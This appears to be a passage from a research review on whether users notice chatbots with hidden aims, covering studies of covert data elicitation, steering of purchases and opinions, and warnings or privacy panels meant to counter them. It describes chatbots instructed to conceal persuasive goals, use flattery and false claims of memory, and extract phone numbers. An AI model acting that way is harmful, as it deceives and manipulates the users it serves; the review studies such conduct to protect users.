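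Participants knew that Day was an AI imitating a person and that other people might read what they wrote. They did not know about the profiles or the goals. The researchers interviewed them in stages, first going through each person's own transcripts, then showing them excerpts from other people's, and finally revealing what Day had recorded about them and what it had been trying to learn.

Half of the participants (11 of 22) said that Day sometimes felt as if it "had its own agenda", mainly because of the way it asked questions. One felt pushed by questions that came too fast. But participants who sensed an agenda did not necessarily know what it was, and learning Day's goals changed how all 22 saw their conversations. One said, "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals". The study did not test whether participants could identify the goals, so it can't show how many would have named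 them correctly.

The 50% figure is not a detection rate, because no participants talked to a version of Day without hidden goals. Such a version might have seemed just as purposeful if it asked as many questions. Day's style was also quite conspicuous, since it could refuse to drop a subject or say it was bored and wanted to talk about something else. The researchers recruited the participants, who were mostly young (average age 24), through personal networks.

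Some participants also recognised part of the purpose and cooperated with it. One said she felt she had to give more insight into herself because the research was about values. Yun and colleagues studied how people perceived Day, not how much they disclosed to it, so the effect of this awareness on disclosure is unknown.

In the interviews, after seeing Day's instructions, 11 participants reconsidered moments when it had seemed to learn from them. One had thought that Day learned not to dig deeper, then realised that this version never dug deeper. Another concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". If the researchers had waited until then to ask about suspicion, they would have recorded views that participants had formed in hindsight.

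Reading other people's transcripts also made participants suspicious. Before the reveal, many began to wonder whether replies that had seemed personal followed a pattern. Ordinary users see only their own conversations, so they can't make this comparison. A tester could measure its effect by showing a random half of participants a few other people's transcripts before asking everyone about hidden aims. If that half identifies the aim much more often, comparing many users' conversations would catch covert elicitation better than relying on individuals to report it.

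### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether another person was lying. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies but mistook 39% of the true statements for lies, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2. Professionals such as police officers did no better than other people.

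These people had an easier task than chatbot users in one respect, because they knew that some of the statements were lies and only had to find them, while the student was trying to plan for three exams. But most of the experiments used short recordings of strangers, which made the task harder because the judges couldn't ask questions or check facts. A user can ask the chatbot why it requested a phone number, although the answer may be false.

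The d′ values for the steering studies are mostly above 0.2, but this doesn't mean that people spot manipulative chatbots better than they spot lies. Participants in the steering studies judged whole conversations rather than single statements, and the chatbot kept pushing one option throughout. Covert elicitation may also involve no lie, so even a perfect lie detector would miss some of it.

As with automated judges, false alarms far outnumber correct suspicions when hidden aims are rare. If 2% of chatbots covertly collected information, and users suspected those chatbots as often as people in those experiments suspected lies, and the other chatbots as often as people suspected truths, only 2.4% of users' suspicions would be correct.

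## Does noticing or being warned change what people do?

Users who notice that a chatbot is trying to get their personal information may give it anyway. The student in the study-planning example might suspect that the company wants phone numbers for marketing, but still enter theirs because the reminders sound useful. Evaluators who count only what a chatbot obtains from unsuspecting users leave this student out, and so assume that noticing protects people.

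Most of the relevant experiments studied attempts to steer people's choices and opinions. People in these experiments often recognised an attempt to influence them but still went along with it. In one experiment, warnings changed what people did without making them report more manipulation.

### Noticing without resisting

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), 528 British participants chose between two Haruki Murakami novels after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant had instructions to favour one novel without lying. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other one.

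About 61% of the study's participants noticed the steering. The researchers had made this fairly easy by telling everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books, and by offering a bonus for correct answers about the steering. Of those who noticed, 96.3% named the right book, so few were guessing. The steering still significantly affected the choices of those who noticed. The effect seemed larger among people who hadn't noticed, but the evidence for that difference was weak (p = 0.09).

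Someone can see that a bookseller is promoting a novel and still want to read it, so choosing the promoted book was not necessarily a mistake. A user might similarly decide that reminders are worth a few marketing calls, but that choice is informed only if the reminders exist. The student could notice that the company wanted the phone number and still not know that the offer was false.

The experiment can't show how much noticing protects people, because the researchers didn't control who noticed. The assistant may have pushed some people harder, which would have made them both more likely to notice and more likely to choose its book. A better test is to warn a random half of participants.

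In the book study by Salvi and colleagues, the average detection score was about twice as high with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, but 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without them. That difference was not significant, although the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 12 percentage points. When the researchers later explained the persuasion, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 points, whether or not they had seen the labels. People seem to have learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

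### Warnings at the moment of manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog, a program that monitors a chatbot conversation and uses a barking animated dog to warn the user about manipulation. They randomly assigned 150 American adults to five groups of 30. Everyone used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot tried one of five dark patterns, such as flattering the user, praising one hotel much more warmly than another, or claiming to have human memories. Participants then accepted or declined its suggestion, or picked one of two options.

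| Group | Manipulative messages flagged | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. For example, half of the people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings, compared with 13% of those who received these warnings. But flagging did not differ significantly between the groups, and 80% of all participants flagged nothing. People who received dismissable warnings also gave the lowest average rating for how present manipulation was (3.12 on a seven-point scale, against 3.51 without help), although this difference was not significant either.

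Some people may have noticed manipulation without pressing the flag button, because someone who sees a dog barking at a message has little reason to flag it as well. This can't explain the ratings, which people gave after the conversation. The warnings may have made people pause, or people may have taken a bark as a cue to say no, without concluding that the chatbot was manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a warning that needs no reply works through quick judgement, but they did not measure attention or reasoning.

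The warnings could also have made people more cautious in general. In the group with dismissable warnings, about a third of the warnings appeared on messages that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. Participants made some choices after neutral messages too, but the paper's results cover only choices made after manipulative ones, so it is unclear whether people became better at rejecting bad advice or just rejected more advice.

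With 30 people per group, the size of the effect is also uncertain. The fall of 18 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28. Comparing two groups of this size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 points, so the briefings, which came with falls of about 12 points, may also have worked. The experiment does not establish that requiring a written reply weakens a warning either, because the two groups that received warnings did not differ significantly. Participants did not have to stay in the hotel they chose, so they had less reason to be careful than on a real trip.

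### Stating the chatbot's purpose

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this knowledge reduces persuasion. In their study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a particular position on a policy and to hide its persuasive goal. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and a card quoting those instructions.

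On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label, and 6.3 with the card. People learned almost nothing from the AI label, since 98–99% of each group knew they had talked to an AI.

The card halved the persuasion, but its effect size was only 0.25. It had a larger effect (0.49) on people's awareness that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. Even people who had read the chatbot's instructions moved towards its position, perhaps because some found its arguments convincing.

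The card combined the purpose, the method and the order to conceal, so the trial can't show which mattered. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, while a user at home could read the card and leave. The effect might weaken once people have seen many such cards.

A card like this could be useful in a test of covert elicitation, where the tester knows the chatbot's instructions, even though a company that secretly collects phone numbers would not display one. If the chatbot behaves the same way with and without the card, the difference in what it obtains is an estimate of how much it gains by hiding its aim.

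### Annotating manipulative tactics

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave users more detailed help. In their experiment, 488 American adults asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as managing money, while it secretly pushed them towards a harmful view. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and began tagging replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic, and the hidden incentive it might serve.

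People without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the harmful view on a 100-point scale, and people with it moved 3.3 points. The effect size was 0.50, twice that of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card, though the two trials used different chatbots and topics.

This is close to a best case, because the tags came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human coders was close to chance (a kappa of at most 0.106). The two human coders agreed only moderately with each other. A tool for ordinary users would have to work from the text and would make many more mistakes. The experiment also did not include an honest chatbot, so it could not show whether mistaken tags would lead people to reject good advice.

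Before revealing the chatbot's aim, Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought it had been trying to achieve, but the paper does not report what share answered correctly. Answers from people without the interface would be more useful evidence of noticing, because people with it might have answered correctly just by reading the tags.

The interface changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their plans. The effect size was 0.85 for how ethical they thought it was and 0.52 for whether they intended to act on its advice. Of the 1,927 messages that people with the interface wrote, 40.5% showed no resistance and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People more often disputed its claims or asked for something different. The researchers did not code messages from the other group, so it is unclear whether the interface made people push back more. But the messages suggest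 that a tester can't infer from a polite transcript that the user noticed nothing.

### Why disclosure may be different

All these experiments measured choices, attitudes or beliefs, so their results may not carry over to covert elicitation. Elicitation may be easier to resist than persuasion. To resist a persuasive argument, a person has to work out what is wrong with it, but someone who learns that a chatbot is eliciting their phone number can withhold it.

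A late warning is less useful for protecting personal information, however, because people can't take back a phone number the way they can change their minds about a hotel. In the London trial, Mistral 7B usually asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges, so a warning after the third reply, as in DISARM, would have come too late for many users.

### Highlighting personal information before users send it

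A privacy panel that checks each message before it leaves the user's computer avoids this problem. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested one with ten computer science students. The students used a copy of ChatGPT's interface for tasks such as searching a contract or summarising emails. In the second of two sessions, the panel highlighted names, contact details, dates of birth and US social security numbers in their draft messages. Students could replace an item with a label such as "[SSN]", swap it for a fake one, make some items vaguer, or send the message unchanged.

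Without the panel, eight students showed no sign of considering privacy, and none disguised any details. With it, nine tried to send sensitive information and were warned. Three masked everything the panel had highlighted, five masked some of it, and one sent it all. Four students also began removing sensitive details before the panel could highlight them.

The designers made the panel ignore health and financial information to see whether students would protect it themselves, and only one did. Four others noticed or suspected that the panel had missed sensitive details in their messages, such as a bank account number, but did nothing about them. A panel that misses something may therefore make users overconfident, although this one included a note saying that it might not catch everything.

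The sample was tiny and unusually technical, and the information came from the researchers' documents, not the students' own lives. The panel always came second, so practice could explain some of the change. The chatbot also wasn't trying to obtain anything. This matters because students mainly kept details that they thought the task needed, and covert elicitation often works by making an unneeded detail seem necessary. A panel can show users what they are about to disclose, but not whether the chatbot's reason for asking is true. If it highlighted the student's phone number, the student would probably think that the chatbot needed it for the reminders and send it anyway.

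### Resignation

A warning probably adds little for resigned users, who already assume the worst. But resigned users are easy to confuse with busy ones, as the same ten students illustrate.

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, surveyed participants before the sessions and again at least a week afterwards. In the first survey, seven said they were concerned or unsure about what happens to data after they send it. Five of them showed no sign of protecting any information in the session without the panel, which looks like another case of the privacy paradox. But when the panel made protection easy, four of the five masked at least some details. They would have had little reason to do so if they had been resigned, so they seem to have been concentrating on their work.

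Others may disclose information because they think the benefit is worth the risk, rather than because they have given up. Testers can tell these groups apart by asking people who noticed the chatbot's aim why they answered anyway. They may want the service, not mind sharing, find it awkward to refuse, or believe that refusing would make no difference. A clearer warning might help people who misjudged the risk, but it would do little for people who feel they have no choice.

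### False and vague answers

Some participants in the London trial gave false names or ages instead of refusing to answer, which kept the conversation going while protecting their identity. Among the students with the panel, the number who mentioned giving fake details as a form of protection rose from one in the first survey to seven in the later one, while the number who mentioned leaving information out fell from ten to four. The students were only saying what came to mind when asked, so they may not have changed what they do with their own data.

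The students found that false information can make a chatbot less useful. The panel replaced every name with the same fake name, which would have made it hard for the chatbot to tell people apart. One student avoided fake names because he would have had to correct them in the chatbot's reply. Vague answers sometimes worked better. Another student kept only the state and postcode from addresses because the chatbot might need them to estimate travel times.

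The best protection therefore depends on what the task needs. A made-up phone number does the user no harm if the reminders don't exist, but a made-up list of medicines could lead to dangerous advice. A vague answer can protect privacy and still get the user useful help, for example when a budgeting chatbot asks for an exact salary and the user gives a range. Counting only refusals as resistance would miss false and vague answers.

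### Scoring noticing and resistance separately

Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot that is covertly seeking phone numbers, with these invented results:

| | Gave a real number | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the aim | 30 | 20 |
| Did not notice | 25 | 25 |

A test that counts only undetected extraction would score this chatbot at 25%, although it obtained 55 numbers. If the company made the chatbot more blatant, so that 15 of the 25 unsuspecting people noticed but still answered, the score would fall to 10% and the chatbot would look safer while collecting just as many numbers. The people who neither noticed nor gave a number also matter, because they may have protected themselves by habit or by following a rule, like the user in *Power of Words* who wouldn't share a work login. Publishing all four figures lets readers see whether people who noticed were more likely to withhold their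 number.

Even a full table can't show that noticing caused anyone to withhold a number, since cautious people may both notice more and disclose less. Testers should also randomly assign users to a chatbot with or without warnings. A third group could receive equally frequent interruptions unrelated to privacy, such as reminders to save their work. If these reduce disclosure as much as the warnings do, the warnings probably work by making people pause.

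Warnings can also discourage users from sharing useful information. The figures below, again invented, show the average number of true details that users disclose to a chatbot offering health advice.

| | Details the task needs | Unneeded details |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4 | 3 |
| Specific warning | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| General warning | 2 | 1 |

The general warning performs best if a tester counts only unneeded details, but it also halves how much users share of the information the chatbot needs to give good advice. A patient who leaves out how much they drink because of a privacy warning could be worse off than one who mentions a hobby unnecessarily. The tester should also check whether the advice gets worse, because students in the panel study often left details unmasked for fear of a poorer answer, without knowing whether masking them would cause one.

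The same warnings should appear with the benign baseline, since any real detector will sometimes raise false alarms. If users withhold needed details from an honest chatbot as often as from a deceptive one, the warnings have made them more guarded without helping them tell the two apart. Repeating the test over several weeks would show whether people start to dismiss the warnings without reading them.
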